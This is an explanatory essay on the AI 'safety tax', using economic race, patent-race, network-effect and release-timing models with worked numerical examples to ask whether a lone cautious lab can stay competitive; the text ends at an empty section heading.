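# Can one AI lab afford to spend more on safety than its rivals? What race and increasing-returns models say

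## The safety tax and how economists model a race

A safety tax is what an AI lab gives up in compute, time, performance or sales to make its AI safer. A lab is a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and compute is the processing power on which it trains and runs them. If every lab bore the same tax, none would fall behind the others because of it. The problem arises when one lab bears the tax and its rivals do not. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, in models of firms racing to a patent, and over the past decade researchers have written similar models of AI labs. Some of these models imply that a lab bearing the tax alone can no longer compete, while others imply that the tax barely affects its position. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

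*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term "safety tax" to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent system that is not. Many writers call it the "alignment tax". Christiano set out the idea in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He measured a system's efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task, so the tax is the gap between safe AI and the most efficient AI. He thought society had a good chance of handling a gap of 10%, but little chance of handling a tenfold one.

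Compounding explains why Christiano saw such a difference between a 10% gap and a tenfold one. Suppose that money invested in safe AI earns 5% a year. With a 10% gap, money in unsafe AI earns 5.5%, and after ten years the unsafe investment is about 5% larger than the safe one. With a tenfold gap, the unsafe investment earns 50% a year and ends up 35 times as large as the safe one, near the low end of Christiano's own estimate of a 30-fold to 1,000-fold gain in relative influence per decade. The 10% is a guess about how large a gap goodwill among researchers and light regulation could cover. He also allowed that a cautious project could use inefficient AI if its lead over its rivals, in capability or months, was large enough to make up for the inefficiency.

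According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *alignment tax*, Christiano identified two ways to deal with it: get people to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, or find techniques that reduce it. Race models are mainly relevant to the first.

### Four ways to pay

The easiest part of the safety tax to count is the compute that a lab moves from capability research to safety research. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that safety work had used roughly 6% of its research compute during one sampled week that July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). That figure covers one week at one company, and probably not all of it is a tax, because some safety work also makes a product that people would rather buy. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language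 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Most customers preferred it to raw models of similar size. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Jan Leike put the whole development cost of InstructGPT at very roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's, but he judged the usability tax to be clearly negative, meaning that the training made the model easier to use.

Delay is harder to estimate. Leike wrote that OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a sufficiently aligned product, and that by the time of his essay it could do the same in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect that gain to last, because more capable models will eventually need new techniques. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) was much more pessimistic. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he argued that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50%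 longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. A project that would take two years with every corner cut would therefore take at least three. He supported the figure with analogies to space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, where strict reliability requirements do lengthen schedules, and with an argument that people underestimate such work in advance.

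A lab can also release on time and sell a weaker model. Leike proposed measuring this loss by the extra compute the safer model needs when answering to match the unsafe model. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The remaining form is refused sales, for instance when a company declines to build a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties. Real decisions tend to mix these forms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed heavy filtering of biology questions, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China among his company's costly choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot but thinks other considerations forced several of them, so the full cost should not be attributed to safety.

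### What the lab has to keep up with

In most race models, a lab stays competitive if it keeps a good chance of winning the prize, which is the extra value the winner gets beyond what every surviving lab keeps. A lab could lose the prize and still hold a decent share of the market. A lab whose share is shrinking may still earn enough to train its next model, which is all it needs to take part in the next round.

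The same tax can look ruinous or harmless depending on which of these one has in mind. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Christiano thought society could probably cope with a tax of that size. They can both be right, because Leike was asking whether a firm keeps its customers, and Christiano was asking whether safe AI as a whole can compete with unsafe AI with help from regulation and goodwill.

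Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence about income. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The company also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. A prospectus lists whatever might go wrong, so the warning doesn't indicate how large the loss would be. The revenue figure is more informative, but it includes customers who moved from an older Claude model to a new one, and it doesn't show how many of them would have gone to a rival if the new model had come a month late.

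How restraint affects the total risk is a separate question from what it costs the lab. The answer depends largely on whether the risk is private, falling only on the lab that took it, or shared, meaning a disaster that ends every lab's profits. If two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a shared disaster, the total risk is 19%. If one lab halves its own risk, the total falls to 14.5%, and if that lab becomes perfectly safe, 10% remains. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this limit to investors, warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that its own approach may not fully mitigate.

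Now suppose instead that only the winner's AI is powerful enough to cause the disaster. The careful lab's precautions then reduce the risk only if it wins. If both labs are equally likely to win, halving its own risk from 10% to 5% lowers the total risk from 10% to 7.5%. But if its precautions also cut its chance of winning to 20%, the total is 9%, and the lab has given up more than half its chance of the prize to remove one percentage point of risk. If the rival was more reckless from the start, the total could even rise. Similar reasoning presumably lies behind Anthropic's remark, which Mowshowitz quotes, that "you can't do safety from second place".

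### A race between two labs

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, commonly set out such a contest in a payoff table. In this example, two equal labs, A and B, can each be careful or cut corners. Each has a business worth 5, and the winner also gets a prize worth 10. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it wins nine times in ten. Each lab that cuts corners also adds a shared risk, which lowers the expected payoff of both labs by 3. Each cell of the table gives lab A's expected payoff first, then lab B's.

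| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A cuts corners** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

A best response is the choice that gives a lab the highest payoff, given what its rivals do. If B is careful, A gets 10 by being careful and 11 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. Cutting corners is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing its own choice alone. In the only one here, both labs cut corners and get 4 each. Both would be better off if both were careful, because each would get 10.

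The loss arises because each lab ignores the risk it imposes on the other. When A cuts corners, the added risk lowers its own payoff by 3 and B's by another 3, but A considers only its own. The two labs together gain nothing in return, since cutting corners only moves the prize from one to the other. A common rule, meaning a speed limit or a required safety share that binds every lab, would raise each lab's payoff from 4 to 10.

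The trap does depend on the numbers. Write *V* for the prize, *w* for the chance that a lone corner-cutter wins, and *D* for what its added risk costs the corner-cutter itself. Cutting corners pays if

*V* × (*w* − ½) > *D*.

With a prize of 10 and a cost of 3, *w* has to be above 80% for cutting corners to pay. If a lone corner-cutter won only 60% of the time, being careful would be the best response to either choice, and the labs would not need a rule. Even at 90%, a lab that stays careful while its rival cuts corners gets 3, only 1 less than if it cut corners too, because it loses 4 in expected prize money but saves 3 in risk. Its restraint raises the rival's payoff from 4 to 11.

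In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, made informally the argument that the formal models make precise. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that trims its safety spending to move faster improves its own expected rank and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim theirs. This race to the bottom on safety can go on until winning is barely worth it for the winner. They also asked why the same thing doesn't happen among drug companies, which care about speed too. They answered that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for most of the harm they do, and that AI companies face weaker versions of all three.

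Askell and colleagues explain when trust can get labs out of this situation. Let *p* be the probability that a lab assigns to its rival being careful. The lab should be careful if that gives it a higher expected payoff than cutting corners. In the table, being careful is worth 3 + 7*p* and cutting corners 4 + 7*p*, so the lab does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. But suppose that courts or customers take 3 from any lab that cuts corners while its rival is careful. The 11s become 8s, cutting corners is worth 4 + 4*p*, and a lab should be careful if *p* is above one third. There are now two Nash equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both cutting corners, and which one the labs reach depends on how much they trust each other. They acknowledge that a model with only two options is crude, because labs can be careful to different degrees. They add that real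 companies interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than a single round suggests.

### The restrained lab

The argument leaves out how much speed a lab loses for a given amount of safety, and how much that speed matters. To compare the models on this point, we can put the same restrained lab into each. It is one of several otherwise equal labs, and it alone gives up a tenth of its speed or research compute. A tenth is a round number, somewhat above the 6% that Anthropic reported and well below Yudkowsky's 50%. If its rivals need twelve months to build a model, the restrained lab needs thirteen months and ten days at nine tenths of their speed. Giving up a tenth of its compute may slow it less. If progress grows with the square root of compute, the lab loses only about 5% of its speed.

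Whether those forty days matter depends first on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small difference in speed or arrival date changes the odds of winning. If the earliest lab always wins, even by a day, the restrained lab has no chance against otherwise equal rivals, but if luck plays a large part, its chance is nearly the same as theirs. Askell and colleagues note that arriving first may not be an advantage, since a latecomer can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

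A modeller must also decide whether the gap between labs grows or shrinks over time. Under increasing returns, being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, so a forty-day gap in one generation of models becomes longer in the next. Imitation narrows the gap. Anthropic, at least, seems to believe in increasing returns. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own AI development. The race may also have no finish line, in which case the labs compete to stay ahead and the modeller must ask how far behind a lab can fall and still survive.

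A lab's incentive to be careful also depends on who bears the harm from a disaster. A lab that would suffer from its own accidents has a selfish reason to prevent them, and if the risk is shared, it has some reason to care about other labs' accidents too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage its business through public backlash and new regulation.

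In some models, rivals keep their speed whatever a restrained lab does. In others they choose a best response, which may be to speed up and exploit their advantage or to slow down because a competitor has dropped back. Askell and colleagues argue that a race is most dangerous when competitors are close, because a small cut in safety can then change who leads. The same is true in the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, from which they took the idea of a race to the bottom. All of this assumes that labs can see what the others are doing. Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose how much it spends on safety research, so a rival who wanted to match that spending would have little information beyond one week in July.

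## Patent races: what a small delay costs

Economists first studied the effect of a small loss of speed in models of patent races. A patent gives the first inventor the sole right to an invention for some years, so a firm that arrives a day late may get nothing for its research. In the earliest of these models, a lab that gives up a tenth of its speed still loses very little, because luck largely decides who wins. In later models, where labs can be ahead or behind, a small loss of speed does more harm.

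### A race without memory

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes identical firms that each choose how much to spend on research. A firm's spending sets its rate of success, which stays constant however long the firm has been working. At a rate of 1 per year, a firm has about a 1 in 365 chance of making the invention on any given day, provided nobody has made it yet, and would take a year on average. The first firm to succeed takes the prize and the others get nothing.

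If lab *i* has the rate *x*ᵢ, and *X* is the sum of all the labs' rates, its chance of winning is

*x*ᵢ / *X*.

*X* is the rate at which somebody succeeds, and each lab's share of *X* is the probability that it is the one.

Three equal labs each win a third of the time. If one slows by a tenth, it wins 0.9/2.9, or 31.0%, of the time, and each rival wins 34.5%. If it instead gives up a tenth of its compute, its chance is 32.2%, assuming progress grows with the square root of compute. Suppose a lab at full speed would take twelve months on average to finish. Slowing by a tenth adds forty days to the slower lab's average time, but a race among three labs lasts only about four months on average, and the slowdown lengthens it by about four days.

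Starting forty days late lowers the lab's chance of winning more than working a tenth slower throughout. There is a 20% chance that one of its two rivals finishes in that time, so even if the lab then works at full speed, its overall chance of winning drops to 26.7%. The slower pace does less harm because most of these races end before it would put the lab forty days behind.

Vickers (1985) objected in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that models of this kind are not really about races, since nobody in them can be ahead. In these models, a lab that has searched for two years without success is exactly as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that began this morning. The 31.0% is therefore a fair estimate of the loss from being slower when research is mostly luck, but it does not measure the value of a lead.

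### Whether rivals speed up

So far we have assumed that rivals keep their speed fixed. If they choose a best response instead, whether they speed up or slow down depends on how they pay for research. In Loury's model, firms pay the full cost at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, added a running cost that each firm pays until one succeeds, and this reversed the response.

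Write *V* for the prize, *r* for the rate at which labs discount future money and *c*(*x*) for the cost of working at rate *x*. In Loury's version a lab expects to earn

*V* *x*ᵢ / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*ᵢ).

In Lee and Wilde's version, leaving aside any fixed cost at the start, it expects

(*V* *x*ᵢ − *c*(*x*ᵢ)) / (*r* + *X*).

When one lab slows in Loury's model, *X* falls. A given amount of extra research is then a larger fraction of the total and raises a lab's chance of winning by more, so the other labs speed up. A lab responds this way as long as its own rate is smaller than the combined rate of its rivals plus *r*. Three similar labs easily meet that condition. With only two similar labs, the response is close to zero.

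In Lee and Wilde's model, a lab that wins gets the prize, *V*, but gives up the value of still being in the race. It therefore picks the speed at which the cost of a little more speed equals *V* minus that value. When a rival slows down, still being in the race is worth more, because the lab is less likely to lose in the meantime. The lab then gains less by winning, so it slows down too.

A worked example shows how large these responses are. In it, the cost of working at speed x is x²/2, there is no discounting, and the prize in each model is set so that three unrestrained labs would all work at speed 1. One lab then slows to 0.9, and the other two adjust their speeds.

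| How rivals respond | Each rival's speed | Restrained lab's chance |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their speed | 1.000 | 31.0% |
| They pay up front (Loury) | 1.009 | 30.8% |
| They pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 0.991 | 31.2% |

With a tax of a tenth, the rivals change their speed by less than 1% in either model, so it hardly matters which one is right. AI labs buy some computers in advance and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. Vickers tried a model with both kinds of cost and could not determine in general whether more competition raises or lowers each firm's effort.

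Slowing down in these models differs from paying a safety tax because a firm that slows saves money. Near the firm's best speed, the saving almost offsets the loss from its lower chance of winning. A lab that moves compute from capability research to safety research still pays for the compute, so it bears the whole loss, which is 2.3% of the value of the prize when its rivals keep their speed.

In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a model much like Loury's and also studied races without luck, in which an arbitrarily small advantage lets one firm shut out all the others. The two models are opposite extremes in how much a small advantage decides the race, and most of the cases that matter for a restrained lab fall between them.

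### Races in steps

A race that requires several breakthroughs instead of one falls between the extremes. Suppose two labs race to be the first to make *N* breakthroughs, each of which arrives at a constant rate, and one lab works a tenth slower. Whichever lab is ahead, the slower lab makes the next breakthrough with probability 0.9/1.9, or 47.4%. One lab must reach *N* by the time the two have made 2*N* − 1 breakthroughs between them, so the slower lab's chance of winning is the binomial probability that it makes at least *N* of those 2*N* − 1.

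| Breakthroughs needed | Slower lab's chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

These figures are plain arithmetic and don't come from any of the published models. The slower lab's chances fall as the race gets longer because luck averages out. In a race to *N* breakthroughs, the slower lab is on average *N*/10 behind when the faster one finishes, while the typical random swing in the gap grows only with the square root of *N*. Over ten breakthroughs, the average deficit is 1 and the typical swing is about 4. Over a hundred, they are 10 and about 14, and over a thousand, 100 and about 44. More rivals lower the slower lab's chances further, and against two unrestrained labs it wins a race to a hundred breakthroughs only about one time in ten.

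A lead can offset the delay from extra safety work. Working a tenth slower over ten steps hurts a lab's chances about as much as starting one step behind at equal speed, so a lab that starts one step ahead can work that much slower and still have an even chance of winning. The same is roughly true of a ten-step lead in a hundred-step race.

It is hard to know what *N* is for AI. If only a few big ideas matter, a lab that gives up a tenth of its speed is only slightly less likely to win, but if progress consists of thousands of small engineering improvements, the slower lab will almost certainly lose unless it has a lead. The labs may also share the same luck. If the next advance requires an unknown amount of compute that is the same for everyone, a surprise delays both labs alike and doesn't help the slower one. Vickers found that fewer firms stay active as the uncertainties facing them become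 more alike. If those uncertainties are identical and the labs start level, the faster lab always wins, even when there is only one breakthrough to make.

### When a day's lead is enough

All of this assumes that the slower lab keeps going. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a firm that is behind would give up. In their first model, a firm's rate of success rises with its experience, every active firm gains experience at the same pace, and a firm that stops can't come back. They assume the race is profitable for one firm alone but not for two that both stay to the end. Under these conditions, any head start, however small, makes the follower drop out at once, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

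In a simplified example, research costs 1 a month and the patent is worth 25. A lab needs ten months of groundwork, during which it can't succeed, and the invention then takes another ten months on average. A lab working alone expects to spend 20 and earn 5. If two labs start together and neither drops out, each spends 10 on groundwork and then an average of 5 before one of them succeeds. Each has a 50% chance of winning the 25, so each expects to lose 2.5.

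If one lab has a day's head start, then after about two and a half months it has so little groundwork left to pay for that it would continue even against a rival that never quit. At that point the rival, a day behind, would still expect a small loss from continuing, so it would quit. Both labs can work this out in advance, so the follower saves its money by not starting.

A safety tax can reverse the outcome. If the early lab has a day's head start and spends as much as before but works a tenth slower, both in the groundwork and afterwards, its rival reaches the point of no return first and the early lab has to quit. It would have to start about seven weeks early to force the rival out. In the memoryless race, the same slowdown lowered one of two labs' chance of winning by less than three percentage points.

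The follower's position is hopeless only if it cannot get ahead during the race. Fudenberg and colleagues call getting ahead "leapfrogging" and distinguish it from winning by luck at the finish. Their second model allows leapfrogging by splitting the research into two stages. A firm with less experience may still complete the preliminary stage first, and its rival may then drop out. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may drop out at the start, race for a limited time or stay in.

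In the simplest case, with constant rates of success in each stage, both firms compete until one makes the preliminary discovery, and the other then gives up if continuing would be unprofitable. If the rival would give up, a safety tax threatens a lab's position only before the preliminary discovery. A lab that is a tenth slower during the first stage still has a 47% chance of making that discovery before its single rival. Once the rival has gone, the lab can be as careful as its budget allows, since nobody is left to overtake it.

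Leapfrogging can also happen because firms can't watch each other continuously. In a third model, Fudenberg and colleagues let each firm take one or two steps per period, with two steps costing more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees its rival's move only when the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at one step per period. Firms that are level near the finish both take two steps. A firm one step behind randomises between taking two steps and giving up, and the leader randomises between taking two steps and taking one.

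If the prize in their equations is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3, then two labs that are level with one step to go will both sprint, and each expects a profit of 2. If one lab is a step behind, it gives up 60% of the time, and the leader takes the cheap pace 60% of the time. The follower wins only if it sprints while the leader does not and chance then breaks the tie in its favour. This happens 12% of the time, compared with 50% when the labs are level. The leader's expected profit is 7 and the follower's is 0.

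In this model, a larger prize makes the firms race harder and for longer when they are close, but has no effect when the gap is two steps or more. As the delay in observing a rival shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out, as in the first model. So a restrained lab that has fallen slightly behind should prefer rivals who learn about its progress late.

### Effort and the gap

Christopher Harris and John Vickers published several papers on races of this kind between 1985 and 1987. Vickers's thesis describes their model of a race between two players who take turns to move. On each turn, a player decides how much to spend on getting closer to the finish. Each player knows exactly where its rival is, and progress does not depend on luck. If one player is far enough ahead, the other gives up and the leader goes on as if it had never had a rival. If neither is far enough ahead at the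 start, and the prize is worth pursuing, the first to move immediately gets far enough ahead to make the other give up.

Whether a player is "far enough ahead" to make its rival quit depends on the players' distances from the finish, how much each values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future and how efficiently each turns money into progress. A player that wants the prize enough can make its rival quit even when it is further from the finish. A safety tax lowers a lab's efficiency, so it weakens the lab's position without moving it further from the finish. A restrained lab might still keep its rivals out if it is well funded and strongly wants to win.

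Vickers also considered a player that only wants to stop its rival from winning. He had in mind an established monopolist trying to keep a newcomer out, and he found that this aim gives the player some strategic advantage. A careful lab that entered the race chiefly to stop a more reckless one from winning would have a similar aim. It is unclear how much this would help the lab, since it would have to care enough to keep spending after it had lost any hope of profit.

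The thesis then reintroduces luck. In a model that Vickers compares to a tug-of-war, the prize goes to the first of two players to get a certain number of stages ahead. They compete vigorously when they are close. Once one leads, both reduce their effort markedly, although neither stops, and the leader very probably wins. In another model, closer to an ordinary patent race, the winner is the first to complete a given number of stages. Players try hardest when they are close together and near the end.

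These results are encouraging for a lab with a secure lead. It can slow down because its rival is trying less hard or has left, and it can put the resources it saves into safety. But if it spends so much on safety that the rival catches up, both will race harder again. Two labs have the least room to be careful when they are nearly level, which is also when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a race most dangerous.

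A follower that slows down for safety falls further behind than its loss of speed alone would suggest, because its best response to a growing gap is to try less, which widens the gap further. When the follower reduces its effort, the leader does too. In the tug-of-war model, a lab that falls behind because it is careful therefore loses most of its chance at the prize but slows the whole race. Whether that is worth it depends on how a slower race affects safety. None of these models can answer this, because research in them doesn't create a common risk of disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this point about the patent-race literature.

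### How well a patent race fits AI

In these models, a small head start can drive rivals out only if the market cannot reward two labs that both stay to the end. If every lab would make money by staying in, each has a reason to stay whatever its rivals do. Several labs are still in the AI race, which suggests that they or their investors expect more than one to profit. But this is weak evidence, because in these models firms also keep competing while they are nearly level.

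AI labs also aren't racing for a patent that would leave the losers with nothing. Suppose every lab has a business worth 5 and the winner gets a further 10, as in the earlier two-lab table. In a memoryless race between three equal labs, each expects 8.33. The restrained lab expects 8.10 instead, a loss of less than 3%. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a patent does not generally prevent imitation. On their account, a contest is a race when there is a jump in income between arriving second and arriving first. For AI, that jump may be small for a model that a rival matches within weeks and very large for a system that could automate research.

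A race may also offer many prizes in succession. Suppose that two labs make a hundred breakthroughs between them and each breakthrough carries its own prize. The lab that is a tenth slower expects to win about 47 of the prizes. If instead one big prize goes to the first lab to make a hundred breakthroughs, the slower lab wins it only 23% of the time, even though the labs' speeds are the same as before. This is one reason why people who agree about how fast the labs are moving can still disagree about how much a lab would lose by holding back, since they may expect the prizes to be awarded differently.

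With separate prizes, the loss is small on the assumption that winning one doesn't help with the next. Vickers also examined this, in a model of two firms competing for a series of patents on cheaper ways to make a product. One firm can become more and more dominant if they compete fiercely to sell the product, but the firms can take turns in the lead if that competition is milder.

Suppose two firms compete on price, and the leader can make each unit for 1 less than its rival. Both are trying to patent an innovation that would cut the unit cost to 1 below the leader's present cost. Customers buy 10 units at a price equal to the leader's present cost and one unit fewer for each 1 added to the price. If the leader wins the patent, it can charge up to its rival's cost, which gives it a margin of 2 on 9 units, or 18. If the follower wins, it can charge only up to the old leader's cost, for a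 margin of 1 on 10 units, or 10. A firm earns nothing if the other wins, so the leader has 18 at stake and the follower has 10. The leader will therefore outspend the follower and move further ahead.

When firms compete less fiercely, by choosing quantities instead of undercutting each other's prices, the follower can have more to gain than the leader. Vickers found that this happens if the initial cost gap and the innovation are both small. A lab whose customers switch to whichever model is cheapest therefore has more to fear from falling behind than a lab whose customers have other reasons to stay.

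Imitation helps the restrained lab. If labs can copy each other's breakthroughs after a few months, no gap grows beyond a few months' work, and a long race becomes a series of short ones. Secrecy slows imitation, but it also creates the information lags that let a follower catch up unseen. AI labs see their rivals' released models but know much less about the ones still in development, so the result that a day's lead is enough to win probably doesn't apply to them.

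Some newer models leave out the steps and let the modeller set decisiveness as a number. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does this with a logit contest, a formula that turns differences in arrival dates into odds of winning. This leaves open what the number should be, and patent data help only a little. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a 2005 paper by Cohen and Ichii that used records from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The paper connected patent races with interferences, which are disputes over who was first to make an invention that more than one applicant claims, and found evidence that competition in a race leads firms to disclose their inventions sooner.

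This supports the idea that rivalry makes firms hurry, but it doesn't test what happens to a firm that falls behind, because an interference arises only when at least two parties have got far enough to claim the invention. A follower who gave up early, as the models of Fudenberg and colleagues and of Harris and Vickers predict, would never appear in such records. Experimenters can observe that follower directly in the laboratory, where they set the gap and record what each player does next.

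## Network effects and switching costs: what it costs to release second

A lab can still sell its model after a rival releases a similar one, because no patent prevents it. How much it loses by releasing second depends on how many customers have already chosen the rival's product and will not switch. They may stay because of a network effect, which makes a product more valuable as more people use it, or a switching cost, which is whatever a customer has to spend or give up to change suppliers. Either can turn a short delay into a permanent loss, but only under conditions that AI models may not meet.

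### How early customers settle a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of the customers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each customer takes the technology they prefer unless the other has become popular enough to outweigh that preference.

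Suppose labs A and B sell competing models. Half of all customers like A's model better by 3 points, the other half like B's better by 3, and every earlier sale of a model adds 1 point to its value. The first eight customers happen to prefer A, B, B, B, A, B, B and B. Each buys the model they prefer, so B now has six customers and A has two. The ninth customer prefers A, but A's model is now worth 3 + 2 = 5 points to them and B's is worth 6, so they buy from B, as will every customer after them.

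Until one lab is four customers ahead, each new customer is equally likely to choose either lab. Two equal labs each win the market half the time, after sixteen customers on average. If B sells to two customers before A releases anything, A's chance of winning drops to 25%. If B sells to four, A never makes a sale. If A releases on time but safety work has made its model 1 point worse for everybody, A wins 37.5% of the time, the same as if it had released a model as good as B's after B's first sale.

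These losses are large because a few sales outweigh the customers' preferences. If customers preferred their favourite by 30 points instead of 3, a lab would need to get 31 customers ahead to take the market, and a two-customer head start for B would lower A's chance only to 47%. The popularity bonus may also stop growing. If other people's purchases can never add more than 3 points to a model, nobody abandons their favourite and both labs survive.

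Once the market has tipped, the late lab needs larger and larger discounts to win customers back. A discount worth 1 point would have won back the ninth customer. After another hundred sales by B, the discount would have to be worth 101 points. This is one reason Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to change the outcome. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the argument, also stressed that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the final market shares.

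Arthur's customers in this example look only at past sales. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who care about how many people will eventually use a product. Buyers form expectations about the size of each network, firms then decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations are correct. More than one set of expectations can turn out to be correct, so two firms with equal products and costs may end up with very different sales because buyers expected it.

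Suppose ten buyers choose between products A and B at the same time, and each values a product at 1 point for every other buyer who picks it. If everyone expects the others to pick A, then A is worth 9 points to each of them and B is worth nothing, so they all pick A. They would all pick B if they expected the others to pick B. Even if B were better by 8 points, a buyer who expected the other nine to pick A would pick A too.

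A public pause might therefore hurt a lab more than the lost weeks would, if customers took it as a sign that the lab was dropping out. A strong reputation reduces this risk. The teaching site Living Economics suggests that the IBM PC succeeded against an established system partly because buyers expected a machine with IBM's name to succeed. The site offers this as a casual observation, and IBM had many other advantages. Arthur adds that expectations about what later customers will choose can make lock-in worse, since people may join the leader before its lead alone justifies the choice.

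### Releasing before the tests are finished

Neither of these models includes any danger from releasing early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds one. Two firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe, and each can release it in the first of two periods or wait until the second. A firm that waits can test its product before release. A firm that releases early learns for certain whether its product is safe, because an unsafe product causes a disaster. The firm is then partly liable for the disaster and withdraws the product. If the early product is safe and the rival releases in the second period, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

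A worked example shows the effect of this larger share. A safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 500 in liability. The chance that a product is unsafe is 20%. Tests catch every fault, the two products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 20 in that period, because its expected earnings are 80 and its expected liability is 100. If both firms release, they split the market and the liability, so each expects to lose 10.

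The table gives one firm's expected profit over the two periods. Only the share that the first firm keeps varies from row to row.

| Share the first firm keeps | Both release early | It releases alone | It waits, rival releases | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| 70% | 30 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 44 | 16 | 40 |

The two firms together always do best if both wait. If the first to release keeps 60%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If it keeps 80%, each does better by releasing early, so both do, and each gets 30 instead of the 40 it would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A lab that waited to finish testing while its rival released early would get 16 rather than 30.

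In the 70% row, a firm wants to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore Nash equilibria, and fear that the rival will release is enough to produce the second, which is worse. Trust can help here, as in the case Askell and colleagues described. A firm should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to wait. In the 80% row, trust doesn't help, and only a common rule or a higher penalty would make both firms wait. Raising the liability from 500 to more than 640 would be enough.

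The general condition compares the expected first-period loss from releasing alone, *E*, with the gain from being first. That gain is

*G* = *P* × (*k* − ½),

where *P* is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the 100 at stake, and *k* is the share that the first firm keeps. Both firms release early if *G* is larger than *E*. If *G* is between *E*/2 and *E*, they may do so out of fear of missing out. The half appears because a rival that also releases takes half of the customers and with them half of the expected loss. In the example, *E* is 20 and *P* is 80, so early release becomes the only equilibrium once *k* exceeds 75%, and fear of missing out can cause it from 62.5%.

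More similar products make the race worse. If the two products' safety were independent, both would be safe only 64% of the time, a late rival would appear less often, and the first firm would have to keep 81% of the market before early release became the only equilibrium.

The example's result depends on the assumption that a firm with half the market pays half the liability. This is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less so for a model that could escape its developer's control or help somebody make a weapon, since one copy might be enough to cause the harm. If each firm had to pay the full 500 for an unsafe product, a firm that released alongside its rival would expect to lose 20 over the two periods, and it would rather wait even in the 80% row. One firm would still release early, but the other would not follow.

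Firms can also wait too long. Suppose that tests catch only 85% of faults and that the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. If both wait, each now expects 26, because a faulty product sometimes passes its test. If both release early, each gets 30, because they learn in the first period whether the product is faulty and can withdraw in time. But if only one releases early, it gets 24, while its rival watches what happens and gets 36. A lab in such a market does better to release second than first, so both wait and earn 26 instead of 30.

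Choi and colleagues judge release decisions by the firms' joint profit. They find that, for a given first-mover advantage, as risk rises the firms first race to the bottom, then release early too little, and finally show no distortion, because the product is so dangerous that no firm would release it early. Better testing does not reliably help, since it can move the firms from one problem to the other. If the harm to everyone else is very large and the two periods count about equally, society is also better off when both firms wait.

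Three features limit what the model implies for a safety tax. The firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety, and a company can survive the disaster and learn from it. The model also has only two periods, so a firm that releases late is a whole period late. A forty-day delay would presumably leave the first firm with a share much closer to half.

### When the risk drops out of the decision

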